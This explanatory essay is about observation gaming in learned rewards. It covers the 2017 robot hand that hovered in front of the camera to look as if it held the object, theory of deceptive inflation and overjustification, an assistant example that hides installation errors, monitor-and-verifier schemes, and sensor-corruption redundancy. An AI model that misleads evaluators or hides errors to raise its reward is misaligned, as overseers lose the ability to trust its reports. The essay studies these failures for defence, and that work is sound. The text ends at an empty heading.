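# Adding sensors to learned reward functions, and how general the gaming of observations is

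## The grasping robot and the parts of the problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, gets a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more common. In chess or Go, a few lines of code can compute the score by checking who won. Most of what people want from a robot is harder to score, and nobody has a good formula for picking up a cup properly. Researchers therefore often train a second program, a *reward model*, to do the scoring, using human judgements, demonstrations of the task or records of which attempts succeeded.

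A reward model can score only what its sensors record. A robot may move in a way that looks right on camera and raises the reward while the cup it is meant to grasp stays on the table. *Observation gaming* is behaviour that raises a reward computed from observations without achieving the goal. An obvious remedy is to add a second camera or another *modality* (kind of sensing), such as touch, force or sound. Whether that helps depends on where the new sensor goes and what went wrong in the first place. A small case from 2017, which researchers still describe, illustrates both.

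The *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the goal, whether or not anyone can see it, such as where the cup is, whether the fingers press on it, and whether it would fall if the hand rose. An *observation* is the set of sensor readings of the state. Observations are *partial* when different states can produce the same readings. For example, a photograph from the front cannot show whether a finger touches the far side of the cup. The *policy* is the learned rule the robot uses to choose its actions, and the *evaluator* is the person or program whose judgements the reward model learns to reproduce.

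### Learning a reward from comparisons

The 2017 case came from a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, described its three parts in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, as a human, a model of what the human wants, and a learner that maximises that model.

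At the start the policy acts at random. The software picks pairs of clips from its recorded behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to an evaluator, who marks one as better, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell". The reward model learns from these choices to give every moment of behaviour a number, so that the preferred clips get higher totals. Meanwhile a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise those totals. The evaluator then compares new clips from the changed policy, and the process repeats.

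The link between choices and numbers is a formula. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to two clips, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. If the totals are equal, it predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that people choose the higher-scoring clip 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

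The method of Christiano and colleagues allows for human error by assuming that an evaluator answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This assumption accounts for slips of attention, but not for mistakes that most evaluators make in the same direction.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method trained policies that performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that announced the work, a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced less elegant backflips.

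### What the hand did

The grasping robot comes from the blog post, not the paper, and OpenAI gave it two sentences and an animation. A robot hand had to grasp an object, and evaluators judged its attempts from video. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators watched from a single perspective. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that on screen it appeared to be holding the object.

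The formula shows why training did not correct the hovering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators prefer a real grasp to a plain miss 88 per cent of the time, prefer a hand hovering in front of the object to a plain miss just as often, and split evenly between the grasp and the hover. The reward model that best fits these choices gives the grasp and the hover the same total, 2 points above the miss. The hover is also far easier to learn, because the hand only has to be in roughly the right place, while a grasp needs the fingers to close on the object and keep hold of it. Trial and error reaches the hover early and the reward rises. Because the algorithm is trained only on the reward, not on what the designers meant by "grasp", it makes hovering more common.

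*Optimisation pressure* is how hard training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, and it produces the same kind of result without any human in the loop. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of AI systems surprising the people who built them, including one from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the reward was the game's own score. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

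OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators". "Trick" suggests an intention, but the method does not require one. The policy started from random movement, and training kept what scored well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) also speak of deception in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical study of human feedback based on partial observations, but Lang explains in a blog post that the term covers false beliefs that a system induces without wanting to.

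Some errors in a learned reward go away if people keep comparing clips. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the project, describes a policy for the table-tennis game Pong that settled into endless rallies, neither winning nor losing points, after human feedback stopped early in training. The reward model had overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had judged. More comparisons are the natural fix for that error, but they would not have fixed the grasping hand, because evaluators who mistook the hover for a grasp would have kept approving of it.

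*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, concludes from the robot hand that training on human feedback selects for problems that people systematically overlook, even when the system is weak. The numerical example above supports this. The essay also makes the stronger claim that such training makes it much more likely that a future catastrophic error will come with no warning. The 2017 hand fits that claim poorly, since the researchers noticed the problem and dealt with it.

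OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to estimate the hand's depth from the same single camera view, without another sensor. The company said that this "addressed this particular problem" but gave no figures, so it is unknown how often the hand grasped anything after the change. Depth cues also help with only one kind of misreading. A hand at the right depth could still rest against the object without gripping it.

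### Three places for a sensor

The white lines changed what the evaluator saw. A designer could instead have changed what the reward model or the policy receives. These changes are easy to confuse because "adding a camera to the robot" could describe any of them. In the 2017 paper's experiments, evaluators watched video in every task, but the reward model and the policy received video only in the Atari games.

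| | Atari video games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Clips of about 1.7 seconds | Clips of 1.5 seconds |
| Reward model | Four successive images of 84 × 84 pixels | Numerical features, such as positions and velocities |
| Policy | The same images | The same kind of numerical features |

OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward illustrates the right-hand column. It is a short formula that takes the robot's height from one entry in a list of numbers and its backward rotation from another, without using any images.

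Neither the paper nor the post specifies whether the grasping task followed the same pattern. If it did, the reward model may well have received the positions of the hand and the object, which would have been enough to tell a hover from a grasp. It would still have learned to reward the hover, because it was trained to reproduce the choices of people who could not see the difference. Better sensing for the reward model does little when evaluators cannot see what the sensors detect. If a touch sensor fires during real grasps but not during hovers, and evaluators like both equally, the touch reading does not help predict their choices, so training does not push the model to give it weight.

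The opposite mismatch fails too. If a side camera lets the evaluators reliably prefer real grasps but the reward model receives only the front image, the model must give the same score to a grasp and a hover that look identical from the front. The policy then gets no more reward for the grasp, despite the evaluators' better judgement. A distinction has to be available both to whoever supplies the labels and to the model that learns from them. This matters more for the many later robot reward models that take camera images as input.

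Adding sensors to the policy, rather than to the reward function, helps the policy do what its reward already favours. Dactyl, a system that OpenAI later trained to control a robot hand, used three cameras around the hand to work out an object's position and orientation. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* says this was to resolve "ambiguities and occlusion". If the reward favours hovering, a policy that knows precisely where the object is can hover more accurately.

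### Three ways for the reward to go wrong

Sometimes the sensors give the same readings for a good state and a bad one. For example, a hand closed around a ball and a hand held just in front of it might produce the same picture. This is *missing information*, and an evaluator cannot fix it by being more careful. The 2017 experiments had a mild version of this problem. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), but a person cannot see torque in a clip. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty, which in effect limited the goal to what evaluators could observe. They likewise told evaluators to judge only the events they saw in the clip.

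In *sensor tampering*, by contrast, the behaviour changes the sensors or their readings so that they no longer track the state. For example, if the hand swung into the camera's stand and tipped the lens downwards, an object still lying on the table would appear high in the frame, like a lifted object. The 2017 hand only blocked the view, and the camera still accurately showed what was in front of it.

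In a *misjudgement*, the readings contain the evidence, but the evaluator or the reward model misinterprets it. For example, a clip might show the ball's shadow staying still on the table while the hand rises. Evaluators in the paper's experiments averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and could easily miss a shadow at that pace. Something similar may have happened in the Atari game Qbert, where the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

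It is not obvious whether the 2017 hand was a case of missing information or of misjudgement. Lang's post treats it as missing information, because evaluators with one viewing angle could not tell whether the hand had grasped the object. In their study, Lang and colleagues write that evaluators "misinterpreted" the hand's movement, and Dharna and colleagues call it a failure of human perception, which sounds more like misjudgement. The repair, which added white lines to the picture, fits either reading. The lines may have made faint clues to depth, such as the apparent size of the hand, easier to see, or they may have added depth information that the picture lacked. The distinction matters in practice because an added sensor affects each failure differently.

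A new sensor helps with missing information if it responds differently to the two states that looked the same. A side camera would distinguish hovering from grasping, but a second camera next to the first might not. A touch sensor would also distinguish them, although a fingertip sensor that measures only pressure cannot distinguish a ball from the table top. Each sensor helps only with the states it distinguishes, and training may then find another pair that still looks the same.

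How well a new sensor protects against tampering depends on whether a single action can corrupt both it and the old one. If two cameras share a stand, both tip when the hand hits it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single event that makes several sensors wrong at once, and it can make many sensors little more useful than one. A force gauge built into the table would still work after the knock, though some other behaviour might disturb it.

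The case for extra sensing is least clear for misjudgement, because the observations already contained the evidence. Another view may make that evidence plainer, or it may give a hurried evaluator one more thing to look at in the same few seconds. Clearer pictures, longer clips and better-informed evaluators can help as much, and the white lines were a simple example.

The same problem can arise without cameras. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. The user approves of the clean-looking result, and training on that approval rewards hiding the errors. The practical question is whether adding sensors closes the gap between what a reward measures and what its designers want, and whether the gap stays closed when training optimizes hard for the reward. The general question is whether the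 difficulty remains for every reward computed from partial observations, whatever the sensors are.

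## When observations are enough to determine a reward

Suppose a designer may use any rule at all to turn sensor readings into a score. Whether some rule can match the true reward comes down to one condition. Write R(s) for the true reward in state s and O(s) for the readings the sensors give there. A rule f that receives only the readings scores the state f(O(s)). If two states produce the same readings, f has to score them the same, so f can equal R everywhere only if

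R(s) = R(s′) whenever O(s) = O(s′).

Conversely, if states that produce the same readings are always equally good, the designer can give each set of readings the value its states share. This condition is easier to meet when the readings are a whole recording instead of a snapshot. For example, a single frame may not show whether a hand is holding an object, but a clip in which the hand rises and the object stays behind shows that it isn't.

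A new sensor breaks groups of look-alike states into smaller groups. It never merges groups, because the old readings are still there. The split is useful if it separates good states from bad ones. A thermometer beside the robot would divide the states by room temperature, but each group would still contain both grasps and hovers.

### A worked grasping example

In this example, with invented numbers, a real grasp is worth 1 and everything else 0. The evaluator sees clips from a single camera in front. It is about 80 per cent confident that a clip in which the object looks held shows a real grasp, so it gives those clips 0.8 and all others 0. A policy that tries to grasp succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and its failures are visible on camera. A policy that poses the hand in front of the object makes it look held 90 per cent of the time.

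Trying to grasp earns 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on average, and its true value is 0.30. Posing earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and its true value is 0. Training on these scores favours posing, which scores three times as high.

A more sceptical evaluator would not help. Let x be the score for clips in which the object looks held and y the score for all others. Trying to grasp then has an expected score of 0.3x + 0.7y, and posing has 0.9x + 0.1y. If x is larger than y, posing scores higher because it more reliably produces clips in which the object looks held. If y is larger, the highest-scoring policy stays away from the object. If they are equal, every policy scores the same. Lang and colleagues prove the same point with a three-action example in which the best action and a mediocre one look alike, except that the best action sometimes visibly fails. No way of labelling the clips makes the best action score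 highest.

If we add a side camera, the pose no longer looks like a grasp, so the evaluator gives it 0. The evaluator is also confident that anything that looks held from both directions is held, and gives it 1. Trying to grasp then earns 0.30 and posing earns 0, which are the true values.

Some states look like a grasp in both camera views but aren't one. The hand might rest its fingers around the object without pressing on it, close enough that neither view shows a gap. Suppose a policy can do this 60 per cent of the time. Only a touch sensor or an attempt to lift the object can distinguish this pose from a grasp.

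| What the evaluator sees | Trying to grasp | Posing in front | Resting the fingers around the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Front and side cameras | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both cameras and touch | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| True value | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The side camera stops the pose from working, but it also raises the score for loose fingers from 0.48 to 0.60, because the evaluator is more confident when two views match than when it has only one. Posing used to earn the highest reward, and now loose fingers do. Whether this matters depends on what the policy can achieve. If it managed loose fingers less often than a grasp, say only 10 per cent of the time, two cameras would be enough for training to favour the grasp, even though the reward would still be wrong about some states.

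A reward that is right about nearly every state is not always good enough in this way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. It proves that, over all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), two reward functions have this property only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. So an error in the reward usually means that some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. The proof covers every possible policy, though, and a robot in training tries only some of them.

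### What the evaluator believes

In the example the evaluator's 0.8 came from nowhere in particular. Lang and colleagues build a theory around such numbers. Their evaluator sees the readings o from an episode and assigns a probability B(s | o) to every course of events s that might have produced them. Let G(s) be the *return*, the total reward of the episode. The evaluator cannot see G(s) and judges by its average under the belief, which I will call the apparent return:

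G_obs = the sum, over all s, of B(s | o) × G(s).

If the evaluator's belief is 80 per cent "grasp" and 20 per cent "pose", the apparent return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The evaluator's choice between two clips follows the formula from the 2017 method, with apparent returns in place of true ones.

In the theory, the learning system sees the full state and gets unlimited comparisons, but neither helps. The log-odds that the evaluator prefers one clip to another are proportional to the difference between the clips' apparent returns. A reward model that fits the choices perfectly therefore recovers the apparent return, up to a constant that doesn't affect decisions. The touch sensor that only the reward model could read didn't help for the same reason, because the grasp and the pose both carry the label 0.8. The policy then maximises the expected apparent return, J_obs, instead of the expected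 true return, J, which the designers wanted.

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into two parts. The *overestimation error* of an episode is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over a policy's episodes, they satisfy

overestimation − underestimation = J_obs − J.

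A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower J, meaning that it reassures the evaluator at the expense of the task. The paper's example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it documenting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

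Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a state always produces the same readings. Under this assumption, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by J.

The grasping numbers with one camera illustrate the proof. Posing scores 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48 higher than trying to grasp in J_obs and 0.30 lower in J. These differences add up to 0.78, which by the identity above must equal the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation. Overestimation rises from 0 to 0.72, since the evaluator gives 0.8 to a worthless clip nine times in ten. Underestimation falls from 0.06 to 0, since the evaluator undervalued each real grasp by 0.2 and 30 per cent of attempts were real grasps. Whenever this sum is positive, at least one of its two terms must be positive too.

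Under the formal definitions, the pose counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although it doesn't fit the intuitive sense of overjustification as trying too hard to reassure. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true return. Here the error favours the worse policy by 0.78, and its loss in true return is 0.30.

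So the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it assumes that training has produced the wrong policy. Partial observation does not always lead to that outcome. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the policy that training selects looks better than it is but is still the best one available. They also construct cases where the selected policy is better than it looks but is not the best.

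### Hiding errors, and proving that none were hidden

The main example is the software assistant that can suppress error messages. It has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that runs computations on graphics cards, and the evaluator sees only the log. Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −4 − r if the assistant hides the failure, where r is how much the evaluator minds the hiding. The log is the same whether the assistant hides a failure or stops after the drivers.

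If r = 1 and CUDA has a 50 per cent chance of installing, an open attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. An evaluator who finds no mention of CUDA in the log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5), and so values that log at −2. The attempt with errors suppressed therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and training selects it.

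Enough suspicion does discourage hiding failures here. A visible failure scores 5 less than stopping, while silence scores (5 + r)p less, where p is the probability that the evaluator puts on a hidden failure. Hiding a failure therefore scores worse than showing it once p exceeds 5/(5 + r), or 83 per cent for r = 1.

An evaluator who is too suspicious can also cause training to select the wrong behaviour. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. If the evaluator sees no CUDA output and assigns a 90 per cent probability to a hidden failure, they value this correct behaviour at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA install with errors left visible has an expected value of −2.5, even though it fails nine times in ten, so training selects it. This is called overjustification because the agent accepts a worse outcome to justify its behaviour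 to the evaluator.

When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on this case, the assistants switched between hiding and open logging exactly where the formula predicts. In a companion case, the assistant may install a second package, NumPy, and the default log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A trusting evaluator then rewards skipping the installation, while a distrustful one rewards a verbose log despite not wanting to read it. The predictions held there in all but four of the settings Lang and colleagues tried.

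A second log that recorded errors even when the assistant suppressed them would act like the side camera. It would distinguish the hidden failure from the decision to stop without requiring exactly the right level of suspicion. A successful installation would look the same in this log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, but the two successes are equally good in this example, so distinguishing them would not improve ordinary training.

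### Correcting for a known belief

If the problem is that the reward model treats the evaluator's guesses as facts, a designer might correct for those guesses. Suppose the designer knows B exactly for every possible set of readings. By Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues, unlimited comparisons then determine the true return function G up to a constant and up to any function G′ that meets two requirements. The average of G′ under the evaluator's belief must be zero for every set of readings, and G′ must be a sum of rewards for individual states, as the true return is. The set of all such G′ is called the *ambiguity*. For any G′ in this set, an evaluator whose values were G + G′ would make the same choices as one whose values were G, so no learning method can tell the two apart from choices alone.

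In the grasping example, fix the value of a plain miss at 0. Let g be the value of a grasp and h the value of a pose. From the front camera the evaluator's choices reveal one equation:

0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8.

The true values are g = 1 and h = 0, but g = 0 and h = 4 fit equally well, and a policy trained on those values would pose. We can know exactly how the evaluator interprets the picture and still not know how they would rate a pose, because they have never knowingly judged one.

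Sensors reduce the ambiguity by an amount we can count. For deterministic sensors and an evaluator who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, a group of k look-alike episodes leaves k − 1 free numbers. The grasp, the pose and the loose fingers look the same from the front, so they leave two. A side camera distinguishes the pose from the others and leaves one. Touch separates the remaining two episodes and leaves none. Each split removes a free number even if it separates two equally good outcomes, whereas in ordinary training such a split is worthless.

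The software example shows why. Successful installations with and without suppressed errors look the same to the evaluator, which did no harm as long as the reward model copied the evaluator's average. But when the designer tries to recover the separate values, the comparisons reveal only that average, so a reward that gives a huge bonus to success with errors suppressed fits all the evidence. The companion case with verbose logging has no such ambiguity. The requirement that returns be sums of state rewards can also partly substitute for a sensor. In another of the paper's examples, two hidden states look identical, but the delay before the next informative reading depends on which one occurred, so comparing episodes with different delays determines the value of each.

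Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four settings of these software examples, with a simulated evaluator whose belief they supplied to the learning algorithm. Ordinary training found the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version found the optimal policy in three. I would count only two of those three as successes for the correction, because they attribute the third to luck. The two were the settings without ambiguity, where the theory predicts the correction will work. The third had ambiguity, as did the remaining setting, where the learned policy still hid errors. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which using some reward compatible with the evidence does worse than making no correction.

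Two further results make the correction look less fragile. If there is no ambiguity, a small mistake in the assumed belief causes only a small mistake in the inferred return. Noisy observations also do much less harm than missing ones. In one example there are two outcomes, with true values −1 and 2, and the evaluator's reading is right two times in three. The evaluator's expected values given the two readings are then 0 and 1, and a designer who knows the error rate can recover the true values exactly, up to a constant. A touch sensor that often gives wrong readings could therefore be more useful than a second excellent camera beside the first.

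### When the evaluator knows the policy

In the limiting case where the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the clips, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly, J_obs equals J for every policy. Shown a clip that looks like a grasp, this evaluator gives 0 if it knows that the robot always poses and 1 if it knows that the robot always tries to grasp. The two policies' scores then average 0 and 0.30, which are their true values, even with a single camera. Lang and colleagues note that such an evaluator would not need observations at all, because it could work out the value from a description of the policy.

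They call the case unrealistic, and it also protects less than it seems to. Take a policy that tries to grasp in half its attempts and poses in the other half. The object looks held in 15 per cent of attempts because of a grasp and in 45 per cent because of a pose. A perfectly informed evaluator gives every clip in which the object looks held a score of 0.25, the probability that the grasp is real. The average score over all attempts is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is the policy's true value. Yet each of these clips scores 0.25 too high if it shows a pose and 0.75 too low if it shows a grasp. If training now treats those scores as a fixed reward, posing averages 0.225 per attempt and trying to grasp averages 0.075. The policy then moves towards posing and gets worse, even though the evaluator's average score was right. Judging the new policy afresh would lower the scores for everything that looks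 held, including real grasps.

### Rewards that exist and nobody can use

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) discusses this problem under the heading "Partially Observed Goals". Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the system receives its reward directly, even when the rest of the world is hidden from it. But a robot that is supposed to keep an office clean can check whether it has succeeded only through imperfect perception. If designers reward it for seeing no messes, it can earn the full reward by closing its eyes.

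The paper also states that there is always a reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to optimising the true objective. This is consistent with the look-alike condition, despite appearances, because that condition applies to rules that use only the readings. The equivalent reward uses everything the robot has done and observed since the start, and its value at each moment is the expected true reward given that history.

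In the grasping example, the front camera's picture is the same for the grasp and the pose, but the robot's motor commands are different. A score computed from the picture, the commands and an accurate model of how hands and objects move would be near 0 for the pose. The cleaning robot would gain nothing by shutting its eyes, because the score would still count the mess it saw an hour ago. Including the commands also removes the need to know the policy that chose them, provided that the policy had no information beyond the recorded observations and commands.

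*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes this reward as "prohibitively hard to use in practice" because it involves complicated long-term dependencies. For example, whether the office is clean now may depend on what happened in a corner the camera last covered this morning. Constructing the reward also requires a correct model of the world and the true reward for every hidden state, but the true reward is what a learned reward is meant to supply. The observations may contain enough information in principle, but the construction gives no method for extracting it from an evaluator who watches clips.

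### Beliefs about features, and monitors that see everything

Specifying a person's belief over every possible course of events is infeasible for anything larger than a toy problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead uses beliefs about *features*, which are higher-level properties of an episode that the evaluator cares about, such as "the object is held". Each feature has a true strength in an episode, which the evaluator may misjudge. The evaluator's score is the sum of the strengths they believe the features have, each weighted by how much they like the feature.

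They apply this to the 2017 robot hand. If the designer knows that the evaluators mistook the hover for a grasp, their approval is evidence that people like grasps, and the hover gets no reward. In the example above, the evaluators believe "held" with a strength of 0.8 and score the clip 0.8, so "held" is worth 1. The reward model then multiplies that value by the true strength of "held", which is 0 for a hover and 1 for a grasp.

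This qualifies the earlier point about extra inputs. A touch sensor that only the training system can read becomes useful if the system is also given the evaluator's beliefs. The system can then attach the label to the event the evaluator believed happened and use the touch reading to check whether it did, even if the evaluator cannot tell.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's feature beliefs, across all available observations, are varied enough that linear combinations of them reproduce the true features of every possible episode. This condition is much weaker than requiring a separate set of readings for every state. But if evaluators never form a belief that involves some feature, their feedback gives no information about its value. The method also requires the evaluator's list of features, which Lang and Forré concede nobody has. They propose, but did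 not test, using a broader model of the evaluator that can represent whatever the true model can, perhaps built from a large pretrained AI model.

The same structure appears in later work on language models. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) assumes that the reward depends only on the text an AI system writes, while the user's benefit depends only on what the system does. If the same text can accompany different behaviours, the reward cannot rank them. This is the look-alike condition with a transcript in place of a camera. The paper's theorem also states that the system will, on average, promise more compliance than it delivers. That direction comes from an added assumption that training favours helpful-sounding text, because look-alikes alone would allow an error either way.

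Li and colleagues argue that hand-specified beliefs do not carry over to open-ended tasks, so they drop the model of the evaluator. They add a monitor, which reads the complete record of what the system did and looks for deception, and a verifier, which checks the monitor's accusations and penalizes the system for the valid ones. In the equilibrium they define, the monitor finds the best accusation for every record and the system responds as well as it can. If the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds what a policy gains from evaluation error, every equilibrium is free of deception. For the pose, that means a penalty above 0.78 per attempt. If the verifier is imperfect, the result requires a correspondingly larger penalty and a verifier error below half the reward for a correct accusation.

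The guarantee is valid under its assumptions, but one of them is that the full information exists somewhere. A software agent leaves a record of its commands and files, but a robot hand's record of motor commands doesn't show whether it is really holding the object, so a monitor has to infer that from sensors.

### Idealised evaluators and real ones

Lang and colleagues call their model of the evaluator optimistic because real people are less rational and the problems in practice should be at least as bad. That is fair for the evaluator, but the theorems also idealise the rest of the training process, and the effect of that is less clear. They concern the policy that scores best after unlimited comparisons, whereas real training stops after a few hundred or a few thousand and may never find the pose. A real reward model might also generalise from a few clips to something closer to the designers'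 intention than its labels justify, or to something further away. The theorems therefore show what can go wrong, but a designer cannot use them to estimate how often robots will end up hovering.

The model of Lang and colleagues also assumes that the policy sees the full state, which most robots do not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) instead uses a game in which the human and the AI assistant each receive their own partial observations and both act. Lang and colleagues' model further assumes that sensor readings depend only on the state. As they point out, this leaves out a system that reports its own results in words. It also means that the groups of states with identical readings stay fixed, whereas a policy that corrupts its sensors can create new ones.

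When deciding whether to buy another camera, the largest gap in the theory is its treatment of B, the evaluator's belief. The theorems accept any belief, sensible or not, and B does not distinguish misjudgement from missing information. Training fails in the same way under both. A camera that separates outcomes that previously looked alike makes a better reward possible, but the reward improves only if the evaluator's belief responds to the difference. How much a second view changes a hurried evaluator's judgement has to be measured.

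## Redundant sensors when some are corrupted

The theorems about partial observations assume that every sensor reports accurately. Tampering breaks that assumption, so a designer who adds sensors needs to know how many can give false readings before the rest no longer reveal the state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give an exact answer for a simple class of control systems. They were concerned with industrial sabotage, such as an attack in 2000 that flooded a park and a river in Queensland with a million litres of sewage.

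### Five sensors with two or three corrupted

Suppose five sensors each measure the height of an object that a robot should lift 20 cm off a table. The object is still on the table, but two corrupted sensors read 20, so the readings are 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20. If at most two sensors can be wrong, the height must be 0, because a height of 20 would make three of them wrong. If a third sensor is corrupted in the same way, the readings become 0, 0, 20, 20 and 20. If up to three sensors can be wrong, both heights fit these readings. Anyone who still assumes at most two errors will wrongly conclude that the robot has lifted the object.

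Fawzi and colleagues consider a system in which q corrupted sensors can report anything. They prove that an engineer can always recover the state if and only if any two different states give different readings on more than 2q sensors.

Suppose states A and B differ on only 2q sensors, and split those sensors into two groups of q. If the true state is A, corruption could make the first group show B's readings. If the true state is B, corruption could make the second group show A's readings. Both cases produce the same full set of readings, so no method can tell A from B.

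Any two heights differ on all five height sensors. Five is more than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3, so the sensors can correct two errors but not three. No set of sensors can correct errors in half or more of them, and almost all systems of the kind that Fawzi and colleagues study can correct any smaller number. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for correcting q errors, which is that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed.

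When q is 0, the rule reduces to the look-alike condition, applied to every pair of states instead of only those of different value.

Redundancy has to be counted separately for each pair of states, so it is easy to overestimate. For example, a robot hand with four cameras and one touch sensor may need to distinguish a real grasp from fingers that rest around the object without pressing. If the camera images are the same in both cases, only the touch sensor can tell them apart. Corrupting the touch sensor is then enough to hide the difference, and adding more cameras with the same limitation would not help. The hand would need three touch sensors to withstand a fault in one.

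With two sensors, an engineer can notice that they disagree but cannot tell which one is wrong. In general, detecting errors when up to q sensors are corrupted requires that the state stay determined after removing any q sensors, while recovering the correct state requires this after removing any 2q. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends both conditions beyond the linear systems of the original theorem.

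Sensors that cannot settle the state may still narrow it down. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) distinguishes three cases, which the height example illustrates:

| Sensors that may be wrong, out of five | Heights that fit the readings |
|---|---|
| Up to two | Only the true height |
| Three | Any height that at least two sensors report, so two heights at most |
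| Four | Any height that at least one sensor reports, so five at most |
| Five | Any height |

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) uses such short lists to keep a system safe without knowing its state, by finding conditions under which the controller can avoid danger in every state on the list. A reward could similarly be based on the worst state on the list. The readings 0, 0, 20, 20 and 20 would then give no reward. The drawback is that a robot that did lift the object, but had two broken sensors, would also get no reward.

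False readings do the most damage when they agree. If the three corrupted sensors read 5, 12 and 20 instead of all reading 20, the engineer can still find the true height, 0, because it is the only one that two sensors report. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that, under a weaker redundancy condition than the usual one, recovery fails only if enough of the corrupted estimates share the same false value. Random faults rarely produce such agreement, but a physical decoy easily does, because every sensor that observes it reports the same thing.

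### What the theorem takes for granted

The original theorem applies to linear systems whose laws of motion the engineer knows. It also assumes that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same, because an attacker needs time to take over a sensor and is unlikely to give it up. But a robot arm may block the left camera one second and the right camera the next, so a designer applying the theorem has to count both cameras as corrupted for the whole recording.

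The recording also helps because a sensor counts as distinguishing two states if its readings differ at any moment. But in a linear system whose state is described by n numbers, measurements after the first n do not improve the ability to correct errors.

Even checking how much redundancy a system has can be difficult. The direct method removes each possible combination of sensors and tests whether the rest still determine the state. The number of combinations doubles with every added sensor, from 32 for five sensors to about a million billion for fifty. Fawzi and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a much faster general method.

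Later researchers extended the recovery result to noisy sensors, where the estimate gets gradually worse instead of failing outright. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) warns that a safety guarantee built on such an estimate can still fail suddenly. The same would be true of a reward that equals 1 when the object is more than 10 cm above the table. As the error in the estimate grows, the reward does not change until the estimate crosses 10 cm, and then the robot receives the full reward for an object it never lifted.

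The most important assumption is the value of q, the maximum number of sensors that can be wrong. A designer can use the theorem to work out what follows if at most two sensors are wrong, but not to check whether two is the right limit.

### When the reward signal is corrupted

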